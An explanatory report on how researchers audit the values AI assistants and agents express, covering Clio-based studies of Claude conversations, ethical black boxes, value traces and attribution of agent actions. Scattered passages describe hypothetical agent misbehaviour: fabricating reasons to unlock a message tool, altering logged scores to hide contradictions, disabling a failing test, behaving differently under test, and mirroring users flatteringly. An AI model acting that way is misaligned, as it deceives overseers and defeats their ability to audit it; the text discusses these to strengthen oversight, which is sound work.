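Test designers have to guess which value conflicts people will bring to an assistant, and a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Studying users' past conversations with an assistant largely avoids both problems, but these conversations are full of medical, legal and family details, so a developer can't simply hand them to researchers. Much of the evidence on the values assistants express in everyday use comes from Anthropic, which had Claude models read people's conversations with Claude and report only the patterns.

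### Summaries in place of transcripts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that summarizes groups of similar conversations. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for answers that have similar meanings, and a standard clustering method uses these numbers to group similar answers. Another model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards any group with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. The analyst sees only the remaining groups.

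To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts on known topics. The tool put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but values are harder to recognise than topics.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this approach to look for values. They began with 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans between 18 and 25 February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated how much judgement each conversation required, on four levels: purely objective (asking for the capital of France), mostly objective (asking for the symptoms of diabetes), mostly subjective (planning a trip to Italy) and purely subjective (deciding whether to become a vegetarian). The researchers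 kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's replies, describing each in one to four words. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. They told the model to look for places where Claude supported the user's aims, added considerations of its own or redirected the request. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role suggests "personal agency", while advice to learn new skills suggests "professional growth". Most of these are revealed values, because the model inferred them from what the reply did.

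Huang and colleagues also ran their instructions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In one, a user demands proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the assistant describes both sides of the debate and recommends asking a scholar. The labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, a user wants shorter product titles for artificial cakes, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Both conversations passed the filter for subjectivity, although most overseers would see no ethical choice in the second.

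This produced 3,307 distinct values, with about four mentions per conversation. Clustering and some editing by hand sorted them into five broad groups.

| Group | Typical concerns | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | efficiency, quality, good use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | rigour, logical consistency | 22.2% |
| Social | respect, community welfare | 21.4% |
| Protective | safety, preventing harm | 13.9% |
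| Personal | authenticity, personal growth | 11.1% |

### How people checked the labels

Six reviewers examined the method's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged that the values attributed to Claude matched the conversation in 79 of the 80 cases (98.8%).

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because accepting a model's reasonable list is easier than writing the same one independently. The reviewers thought of values they would have listed, then checked that the model's list covered them and that its reasoning didn't infer too much or too little. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other. The check shows that people find the labels plausible, but two careful readers might still label the same conversation differently.

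The reviewers had trouble with text that Claude wrote on a user's behalf. If Claude writes a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the words, but it is doubtful that Claude holds that value. The same problem arises with advertisements and campaign posts.

### Which values go with which tasks

A count of labels can't show which values belong to a particular task, because some values are common everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used the adjusted residual, which compares the observed count O with the count E that would be expected if value and task were unrelated:

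r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where p is the value's share of all labels and q is the task's share.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels, of which 500 are "healthy boundaries" and 400 come from conversations about relationships. If the two were unrelated, 500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20 labels would fall in both categories. If the actual number is 60, the residual is 40 / √(20 × 0.95 × 0.96), or 9.4. Suppose also that 2,000 labels are "transparency" and 84 of those come from conversations about relationships. The expected number is 80, so the residual is only 0.5. Transparency appears more often than healthy boundaries in these conversations, but it isn't characteristic of them.

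A residual of about 2 would usually count as significant in a single comparison. Applied to 3,307 values, that threshold would flag about 165 by chance, so Huang and colleagues required 4.33. Residuals also grow with sample size, so overseers shouldn't compare residuals from samples of different sizes. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would raise the residual of 9.4 to nearly 30.

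In Claude's real conversations, "healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events (a residual of 24.55), and "human agency" with the ethics of technology. The most common values were less specific. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9%, and "transparency" in 17.4%. These describe how Claude does its job more than which values it would put ahead of others, so the rarer values are usually more informative to an overseer.

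### Agreement, resistance and rare values

The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude tended to express it too, and when they expressed "deception", it tended to respond with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, which includes any refusal. In most of these conversations, users wanted harmful or explicit content.

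Claude expressed "patient autonomy" in 60.7% of the conversations in which a user expressed it. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this kind of mirroring is appropriate or a form of flattery. The figure also can't show whether the model would consider autonomy unprompted. A clinic choosing a model for its care robot would need to know this, because an order to finish the evening medication list doesn't mention autonomy.

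Huang and colleagues also searched separately for values that Claude stated outright. Claude did this more often when it resisted or redirected a user, and the stated values were more often about ethics and knowledge, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". They suggest that resistance may reveal the model's core priorities. A simpler explanation is that Claude has more need to give a reason when it refuses a request than when it helps as usual.

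The rarest value labels may be the most useful to an overseer. Labels such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most such labels appeared in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. They clustered around particular tasks, which suggested possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and the researchers passed these to Anthropic's safety teams. The researchers did not have to list such values in advance to find them.

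### The same users or different ones

Models are hard to compare in real use because people bring different requests to each one. Huang and colleagues collected further samples for two other Claude models, and the rates of strong resistance illustrate this problem.

| Conversations | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective ones | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
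| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus resisted its users at least three times as often as the other two models, but it resisted less often than either of them in both tasks that the researchers matched. The overall gap must come from other tasks or a different mix of tasks. People used Opus heavily for academic papers and fiction. An overseer who saw only the overall rates would probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Opus was the strictest model.

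Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus is more "values-laden" even within the same task. Its rate of strong support for users in creative writing (58.7%, compared with 40.2% and 37.2% for the other two models) fits that conclusion, but its rate of resistance doesn't.

### Four axes from thousands of values

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. It covered 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. The equal split makes the comparisons fairer, but the sample doesn't reflect how often people use each language.

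The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339, and a Claude model marked each of these as present or absent in every conversation. They then used dimensionality reduction to replace values that tend to appear together with a few axes. In a simplified example, "warmth" and "encouragement" might each count +1 on an axis, and "accuracy" and "rigour" −1. A conversation marked with warmth, encouragement and accuracy would score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, slightly towards the warm end.

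Four axes resulted:

- deference or caution, where respect for preferences is at one end and harm reduction at the other;
- warmth or rigour, which sets encouragement against accuracy;
- depth or brevity, which sets nuance against doing only what the user asked;
- candour or execution, which sets honesty about uncertainty against a polished result.

The first is close to the care robot's conflict between a patient's freedom and her health. The last two are not true opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

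Together, the four axes account for 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, which seriously limits their use to an overseer. For instance, a model could start giving much less weight to privacy, and its position on all four axes might barely change.

### How much models and languages differed

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average across all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential, at 0.14 in the other direction. The gap of 0.38 is small compared with the variation between conversations. If each model's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This difference is too small for an overseer to identify the model from a single reply,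 but it would affect many people across a million replies.

Opus 4.7 favoured depth, by 0.23, and often warned users about risks they hadn't asked about. Sonnet 4.6 favoured warmth, by 0.17, and more often praised users' ideas. Opus 4.6 stayed closest to what users asked for.

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic notes that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might get different impressions of its quality. A clinic whose patients speak several languages could have a similar problem with its robot, and an audit in English alone wouldn't detect it.

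The causes are unknown. Claude has much less training data in some languages, and the data may come from different kinds of writing. Claude may also be following each language's politeness conventions, which could be desirable. Claude's constitution names values such as warmth and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language.

### Why scale matters

Real value conflicts can be rare enough that a small sample would miss most of them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for conflicts between users' values. It looked only in requests for advice, where people often state competing priorities, and just 92 of the 10,000 were requests for advice. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 6,400 requests for advice, and at most that many conflicts of this kind. The search deliberately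 excluded conflicts that arise in other tasks or later in a conversation.

Huang and colleagues classed 44% of conversations as subjective, and the contrast with that figure comes mainly from the definitions. They counted any request that needs judgement, including the one for titles for artificial cakes. Their percentages therefore describe Claude's everyday manner well but are less informative about what it does when serving one value means giving up another.

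### What a transcript leaves out

A value label records that a reply appears to serve a value. If the care robot messages the doctor only to close a task before the night shift but tells the patient that her health came first, a model reading the exchange would probably label it "patient wellbeing". Analysts have only group summaries, so they can't test that label with an altered case. Huang and colleagues accept that conversations alone can't fully determine underlying values.

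The labels also come only from the assistant's messages. A model's reasoning before a reply may include a decision not to warn the user, and the reply would look the same as one from a model whose reasoning never mentioned a warning.

The subjectivity filter removes more than half of the conversations, including some that involve values. A request such as "Debug this function" counts as mostly objective, so if a model dishonestly made the code appear to work by disabling a failing test, the study would miss it. The filter could also remove a factual answer about a medicine that leaves out a side effect.

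Clio also misses rare cases because it drops small groups of conversations to protect privacy. It can reveal a jailbreak that dozens of people use, but not a disastrous reply that occurs only once. Because of these privacy restrictions, Huang and colleagues could normally relate only two attributes at a time, such as value and task, and needed an extra sample to bring in a third.

### Claude's conversations, read by Claude

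In both studies, a developer used its own model to evaluate its own models. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may tend to find "helpful" behaviour because its training emphasised helpfulness. They add that Claude may understand the principles behind another Claude model's replies better than an outside model would. Both could be true, and the check on 80 conversations is too small to show how much bias there is.

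In the follow-up, Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations along with those of the two Opus models. Anthropic tested for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic also reports that the results match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder objects that this match isn't an independent check, because the profiles agree with Anthropic's own descriptions. Having another company's model label the same conversations would be a better test.

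Huang and colleagues published their instructions, the full list of values and how often each occurred, so outsiders can examine how they grouped the values or try the instructions on public conversations. Arora and colleagues used very similar instructions to find values in the replies of the open models they had trained. Outsiders still cannot check whether "harm prevention" was the right label for a particular conversation with Claude.

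In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and released the aggregate data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic paid for the runs and reviewed every group of results before sharing it, so the institutions still depended on Anthropic for their findings.

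Wider access also puts users' privacy at risk. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that Clio's summaries can be made to leak private information.

### Other developers and deployed agents

Most large studies of other assistants have not measured the values those assistants express in real conversations. OpenAI analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations with similar privacy protections, but tracked what people use ChatGPT for, not which values it expresses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models on values, using scoring criteria drawn from the public, but it used prepared prompts. Overseers therefore can't yet tell whether a preference for "helpfulness" and "professionalism" is particular to Claude or common among assistants.

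There is even less evidence about deployed agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. A Claude model estimated how risky each call was and how independently the agent was acting. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. One of the riskier groups consisted of agents retrieving patients' medical records.

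An overseer can use these figures to help judge how much harm an agent could do, but not to identify the values behind its actions. Two studies of programming agents have the same limit. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) classified what agents did in 143,209 attempts at benchmark tasks, and *Wink* (2026) measured misbehaviour in deployed agents.

Inferring values from agents' records would be harder than inferring them from conversations. Anthropic can follow Claude Code from the start of a session to the end, but it sees the tool calls of other companies' agents one at a time. If the care robot were one of those agents, Anthropic would see its message to the doctor as a single action. It couldn't tell whether the robot had reported the patient immediately or had first asked why she refused, reminded her twice and warned her. Even a complete record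 would show only the steps the robot took, not the other options it had weighed.

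## Logs that record the grounds of a decision

Designers can build robots to keep fuller records. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

### A flight recorder for robots

The name is slightly misleading. Its inventors call the box "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one, and it doesn't necessarily record any ethical reasoning. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for the data it should hold. The draft has three types of record:

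- a single "meta data" record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details;
- a single "data data" record, which gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest;
- many "robot data" records, which can cover what the robot sensed, heard, said and did.

The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera pictures about every ten seconds, and users' commands whenever they occur.

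One field in the robot data records a decision as a four-digit code and the reason for it as text. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The field is optional, the manufacturer chooses what the codes mean, and the reason may be blank. A care robot could therefore meet the draft standard by recording only "notified doctor". The format also has no separate place for reasons against the decision.

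*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the box also record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, a component that applies ethical rules to the robot's decisions, so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This would work well for the value-driven agent, whose program looks up scores and applies a clause. A robot that runs on a language model has no ethical governor unless its designers add one.

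### Accidents staged with volunteers

RoboTIPS, a research project in Bristol and Oxford, tested the ethical black box by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and most of them didn't know in advance what would happen. Investigators who hadn't seen the scenario then interviewed the witnesses and studied the log.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the first scenario. Rose, who is elderly, falls in her kitchen, and her robot wanders about instead of calling for help. Its log shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's sensors for a day, that its own sensors were giving faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators link these facts with a counterfactual test, checking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed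 to raise the alarm, partly because a cleaner's disinfectant had damaged its sensors. They recommend, among other things, that the robot alert an engineer instead of Rose when it loses its connection.

The team acted out this scenario twice in 2022 with a Pepper robot, and both times the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, notes that they did so in the pilot even though the witnesses weren't always reliable. RoboTIPS (2025) also describes a 2023 exercise about a girl's robot dog, in which investigators used the log and testimony to find out why the dog's behaviour had changed.

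*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes a third exercise, held in February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms. A colleague falls during a scuffle with him, and later a box falls on Paul's face. When the box fell, every reading in the log dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. But a broken recorder could also produce zeros, so the team recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the machine is on and working. The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but a fault that day had lost the readings from his muscles. The investigators also wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have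 asked more pointed questions.

The exercises are good evidence that people can use such logs to find mechanical causes. They are weaker evidence of how much the logs help, because RoboTIPS doesn't report any comparison with investigators who had no log. None of the accidents resulted from a robot's choice between two values, so the exercises don't show whether a black box would help explain such a choice.

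### One entry in a value trace

A log of the care robot's sensors and actions would record that the patient refused a tablet, the tablet stayed in its box and the robot messaged the doctor. Ramanayake and Nallur's four simulated robots had different value settings, but they would have left much the same log after a patient refused insulin. A value trace would also record what else the robot could have done and what counted for and against each option.

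The entry below is for a refused heart tablet. Accepting the refusal is the baseline and scores zero on both values.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:30 | Measured by the clock |
| Tablet | Still in its box | Measured by the camera |
| Patient's words | "No, not tonight" | Measured by the microphone |
| Meaning of her words | Refusal | Agent's own report |
| Options considered | Accept, remind again, notify the doctor | Agent's own report |
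| Remind again | For: wellbeing +1. Against: freedom −0.4 | Agent's own report |
| Notify the doctor | For: wellbeing +2. Against: freedom −1 | Agent's own report |
| Rule applied | 1 × wellbeing + 1.4 × freedom; highest total wins | Agent's own report |
| Not known | Why she refused; whether she took a dose earlier | Agent's own report |
| Action | Message to the doctor at 21:31 | Measured by the message system |

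Under this rule, notifying is worth 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, another reminder is worth 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, and accepting is worth zero. An overseer can see that the choice was fairly close, and that the robot would have reminded her again if freedom's weight had been above about 1.67. The overseer can also use the entry to predict what the robot should do about other refusals.

How far an overseer can trust the scores and the rule depends on how the robot works. If a program calculates the totals and picks the highest, it can copy the numbers into the log as it uses them, which makes them measurements of the decision process. If a language model fills in the same fields, they are a self-explanation, and the model may have chosen the message before it wrote any of them. Experiments with altered cases can test whether such written reasoning is faithful.

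The measured fields can expose some false reports. Suppose the entry lists the patient's reason as unknown, but her file contains a note that gives it. The entry is false if the harness recorded that the robot opened the note. If the robot never opened the file, the entry is true, but the robot was careless. A low score for freedom in Agent-ValueBench could not distinguish these cases.

### Tracing an action back through its transcript

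Agents that keep no value trace may still leave a saved trajectory. Reading one is slow, because an action may depend on something that happened many steps earlier. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these earlier influences in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*.

Their system takes an action and a question about it, since different parts of one action can rest on different things. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's request. The system returns the source, which is the step where the relevant basis first took effect, and the later steps that carried it forward to the action.

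Outsiders often can't inspect the model that acted, so Liu and colleagues have small open models read the transcript instead. For each question, a template describes an alternative to the real action that lacks the part in question. If an overseer asks which policy led the care robot to message the doctor, the alternative might be to carry on without sending the message. The small model sees the real action and the alternative as options A and B, in both orders. The average margin by which it favours the real action is J. The program then works out how strongly J responds to a small change in each token of the transcript and gives token i the score

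score(i) = ‖∂J/∂e(i)‖ × exp(R(i)/τ),

where e(i) is the list of numbers that represents the token, the double bars add up the sizes of the responses, R(i) is the token's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much that similarity matters. With τ = 1, a similarity of 0.5 multiplies the score by about 1.65. The program adds up the scores within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, which reduces the advantage of long steps.

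Three small models each rank the steps in this way. If all three rank the same step first, the system names it as the source. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses the source from the steps that at least one of them ranked in its top three.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about simulated agents. GPT-5.6 generated candidate answers, and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, then discussed each one and agreed on an answer. On 1,041 questions not used in development, the system named the agreed source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that just read the transcript and answered, scored 60.4%. Accuracy varied widely between types of question.

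| Question | Small models together | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a detail in the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The first row matters most here, because a clinic often conveys its values to an agent through written policy. In one case, a shop's agent confirmed a customer's new address before updating it. The small models picked the clause that requires confirmation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a general statement of what the agent could do. The small models did badly on details mainly because they tended to choose a later mention of a detail instead of the first. They also recovered the full set of intermediate steps exactly in only about 30% of cases, so an overseer would still need to read the transcript.

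### Why a traced source may not be the cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the traced steps "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model", and one of their results supports this. For some trajectories, they could use the model that had acted, Qwen3.5-9B, to trace its own actions. Two models from another family, Granite, found the agreed sources better than Qwen did, although they often would have acted differently in its place. If the method measured what caused the acting model's actions, one would expect that model to do best.

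More likely, the method finds what a careful reader would call the basis of the action, and people used the same standard to check the benchmark's answers. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the 64.5% is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Suppose again that the care robot messages the doctor because of a habit of closing tasks before the night shift. The system would probably identify the clinic's rule about missed doses as the source, because it always identifies some step and can't identify the habit, which came from training and isn't in the transcript. An overseer can start with that answer, then remove the rule from the robot's instructions and check whether the robot still sends the message.

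### Grounds recorded before the action

An agent's harness can also block an action until the agent has recorded a ground for it. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of a "code of conduct", a short document that names an agent's activities and the conditions that permit each one. The paper's main example is an agent that does research by editing programs. The agent may try out a change at any time, but it can commit the change only after forming a hypothesis that supports it. The hypothesis must include a prediction, and the measurements that test it must come from running the program, not from the agent's description of what happened.

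Each rule has three parts, and a clinic could write one for the care robot:

- when the robot drafts a message to the doctor,
- where it has already recorded a ground and a prediction,
- then the harness sends the message.

The agent might record as its reason that missing the tablet endangers the patient, and predict that her blood pressure will exceed 150 by morning. If the morning reading is 125, the log will show that the prediction was wrong.

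Meng and colleagues tried such codes on agents that trained a small language model, sped up a numerical simulation and improved a simulated semiconductor device. In the language model trial, the trace showed that the agent kept returning to settings it had already tried. In the numerical simulation trial, one change sped up the simulation, but the mechanism the agent had given couldn't account for the improvement. An ordinary log of results would have recorded only a success. Meng and colleagues report that the codes did not make the agents' results worse, but they give no figures for the same agents working without a code. They call the trials small and draw only modest conclusions from them.

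None of the trials involved an ethical choice. The rule would prevent the care robot from making up a reason after sending the message, but the robot could still make one up beforehand. A robot already inclined to send the message could learn that writing "danger to her health" gives it access to the message system, and write that every time. The prediction tests whether the robot was right about her blood pressure, but the robot could be right about that and still message the doctor only to clear its task list.

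The recorded actions do make it easier to test the agent on altered cases. Meng and colleagues point out that someone can restart an agent from any point in a recorded run, under different conditions, and compare what it does next. An overseer could restart the agent just before the evening's refusal, with the clock set to the morning, and see whether it still refuses.

### What the law and the standards require

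*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Logs for these systems must record at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

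Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a change that FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists. A care robot that counts as high-risk would probably fall under the 2028 date.

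Neither article requires a record of the values behind a decision. A log that reads "21:30 refused, 21:31 doctor notified" records events, which is what Article 12 is about. Article 14 comes closer, because it is hard to interpret the robot's message correctly without knowing the reasons for it. But a manufacturer could argue that a good manual satisfies Article 14.

Some researchers think Article 12 requires more than most logs contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. On this reading, the care robot's log might have to show whether the nurse thought the doctor was dealing with the refusal, but it still wouldn't have to show how the robot weighed the patient's freedom.

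IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, sets testable levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At the higher levels for users, a system has to answer questions about why it did something and what it would do in another situation. Of the three, this comes closest to requiring a system to state its values, but it could answer the first question with "the tablet was overdue" and name no value. An answer to the second question gives an overseer a prediction to test, though it is still the system's own report.

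### Volume, privacy and tampering

In the draft standard's example, a camera picture takes up 307,200 bytes, so one picture every ten seconds would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day. The black box has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest records when it is full, as aircraft and car recorders do. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives a flight recorder's capacity as 17 to 25 hours and a car's as little as 30 seconds. That is enough after a crash, but a patient may not learn until the following week that the robot reported her, and the record may have been overwritten by then.

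A value trace is only text, so a clinic could keep it for years. But if the clinic deleted the pictures and recordings, later readers would have little to check the robot's reports against. The clinic could therefore keep the measured data from a few minutes around each important decision. The harness should save this data when it detects a set event, such as a message to the doctor, because a robot that chose what to save would keep no evidence of a value conflict it failed to notice.

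Longer storage makes the privacy problem worse. The draft allows sound clips and pictures from a patient's home, and a value trace can reveal more. If the robot decides not to report a refused antibiotic because the patient wants to keep her infection private, everyone who can read the entry explaining that decision can learn about the infection. Liu and colleagues recommend access controls and collecting no more data than necessary. A clinic could let its overseer see the options and weights routinely but open the medical details only after a complaint.

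Anyone with an interest in the outcome may also want to change the log. The draft standard gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. This catches accidental damage, but someone who edits a record on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. A stronger design uses cryptographic codes and includes the previous record's code in each new record, so that changing an old record changes every code after it. If the clinic sends the latest code to an outside body each night, that body can detect any later change to the records the code covers.

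The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this rule conflicts with their aim of having the robot use its box to answer "Why did you just do that?", since the robot would have to read from the box. With language-model agents, the harness also has to keep the log out of reach of the agent's tools, since many agents can edit files.

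### When the agent writes its own record

A secure log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the agent wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues say that investigators should not take a robot's own account at face value. They consider the black box a safety mechanism only when it is part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Meng and colleagues see the same difficulty with agents that act while their user is away, because the agent itself produces most of the record.

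The harness can reduce the problem by filling in every field it can measure and leaving only the rest to the agent. It can also list the tools the robot had, so an overseer will notice if the robot never mentions that it could have asked the patient why she refused.

An overseer can then compare many entries. Suppose the care robot always reports a weight of 1 for wellbeing and 1.4 for freedom. For a refused painkiller, notifying the doctor scores +1 on wellbeing and −1 on freedom, a total of −0.4, so the robot should not send a message. If the message system shows that it did so on several evenings, the reported rule did not produce those choices. A language model could hide the contradiction by scoring the benefit to wellbeing at +2 instead of +1 on those evenings. The overseer should then ask why the score doubled for the same painkiller.

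## What human readers learn from explanations of ethical choices

A doctor who reads the care robot's account of a refused tablet may learn to predict what the robot will do next time, or may only come to trust it more. Researchers can find out which has happened by describing a new case and asking the doctor what the robot will do. Asking whether the explanation was helpful won't show this, because the doctor could say yes in either case.

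### From the lever to the bridge

Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations from their ethical planner in this way. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 questionnaires, after discarding any that took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the trolley problem and a robot's judgement of it, based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. The judgement gave a reason, such as the greater number of lives saved, but didn't name the principle. Some participants also read the robot's judgement of the other option, which made six groups.

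Participants then read the bridge dilemma, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone onto the track. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, or neither is. They were told to set aside their own moral views.

The ratings depended strongly on the principle behind the explanation (F(6,944) = 33.452, where a value near 1 would suggest no effect). Readers of the deontological and do-no-harm explanations thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than readers of the utilitarian explanation did. Adding the rejected alternative to the explanation had no significant effect. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the comparison for themselves.

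Asking about a new dilemma is a good test because readers can't always answer correctly just by remembering the earlier verdict. The deontological and utilitarian robots both permitted pulling the lever, so readers who remembered only that would have made the same prediction for both. Readers predicted different choices for the two robots, so they must have used the reasons. The do-no-harm result is weaker evidence because that robot had already forbidden pulling the lever, and a reader could predict that it would forbid pushing just by repeating its verdict.

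Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show how much better people predict with one than without. It also compared ratings between groups without scoring them as right or wrong. On the usual reading of the bridge dilemma, each of the three principles permits at least one option, so "neither is ethical" is always the wrong prediction. Yet readers of the do-no-harm explanations rated it as significantly more likely than readers of the utilitarian ones did. The explanations therefore affected people's predictions, but partly by making a wrong answer seem more likely.

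Readers of the deontological explanation also had to assume that the robot considers pushing a person inherently bad, because they learned only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Most people would assume this, but whether it holds in the planner depends on the utilities that designers enter.

Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few principles on one kind of dilemma. The two cases are also famous, and some participants probably knew which answers usually go together. A care robot's overseer may need to make a finer distinction, such as whether the robot gives freedom 1.4 or 1.8 times the weight of wellbeing.

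### Teaching by example

An agent can also show people what it does and let them work out its priorities. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had a simulated car choose which examples of its driving to show. The car weighed its distance from other cars against aims such as reaching its goal and keeping a steady speed. The researchers assumed that a viewer begins with many possible sets of weights, θ, and revises their probabilities after each example:

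P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ).

The program chose examples that would make the car's true weights as probable as possible. One example was enough for a perfect reasoner, because none of the other weights considered would have produced exactly the same path. People can't see small differences between paths. The most successful version of the program assumed that viewers rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

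Participants then saw six new traffic situations and tried to pick the car's path from four options. Seeing more examples didn't help (the correlation with performance was 0.03). Participants did do better when they had seen both things the car might do in a given kind of situation, such as merging ahead of another car and merging behind it. People who had seen only one of these did worse on the other than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car always behaved the same way. When the program also made sure to show both, participants did better than those who saw random examples, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

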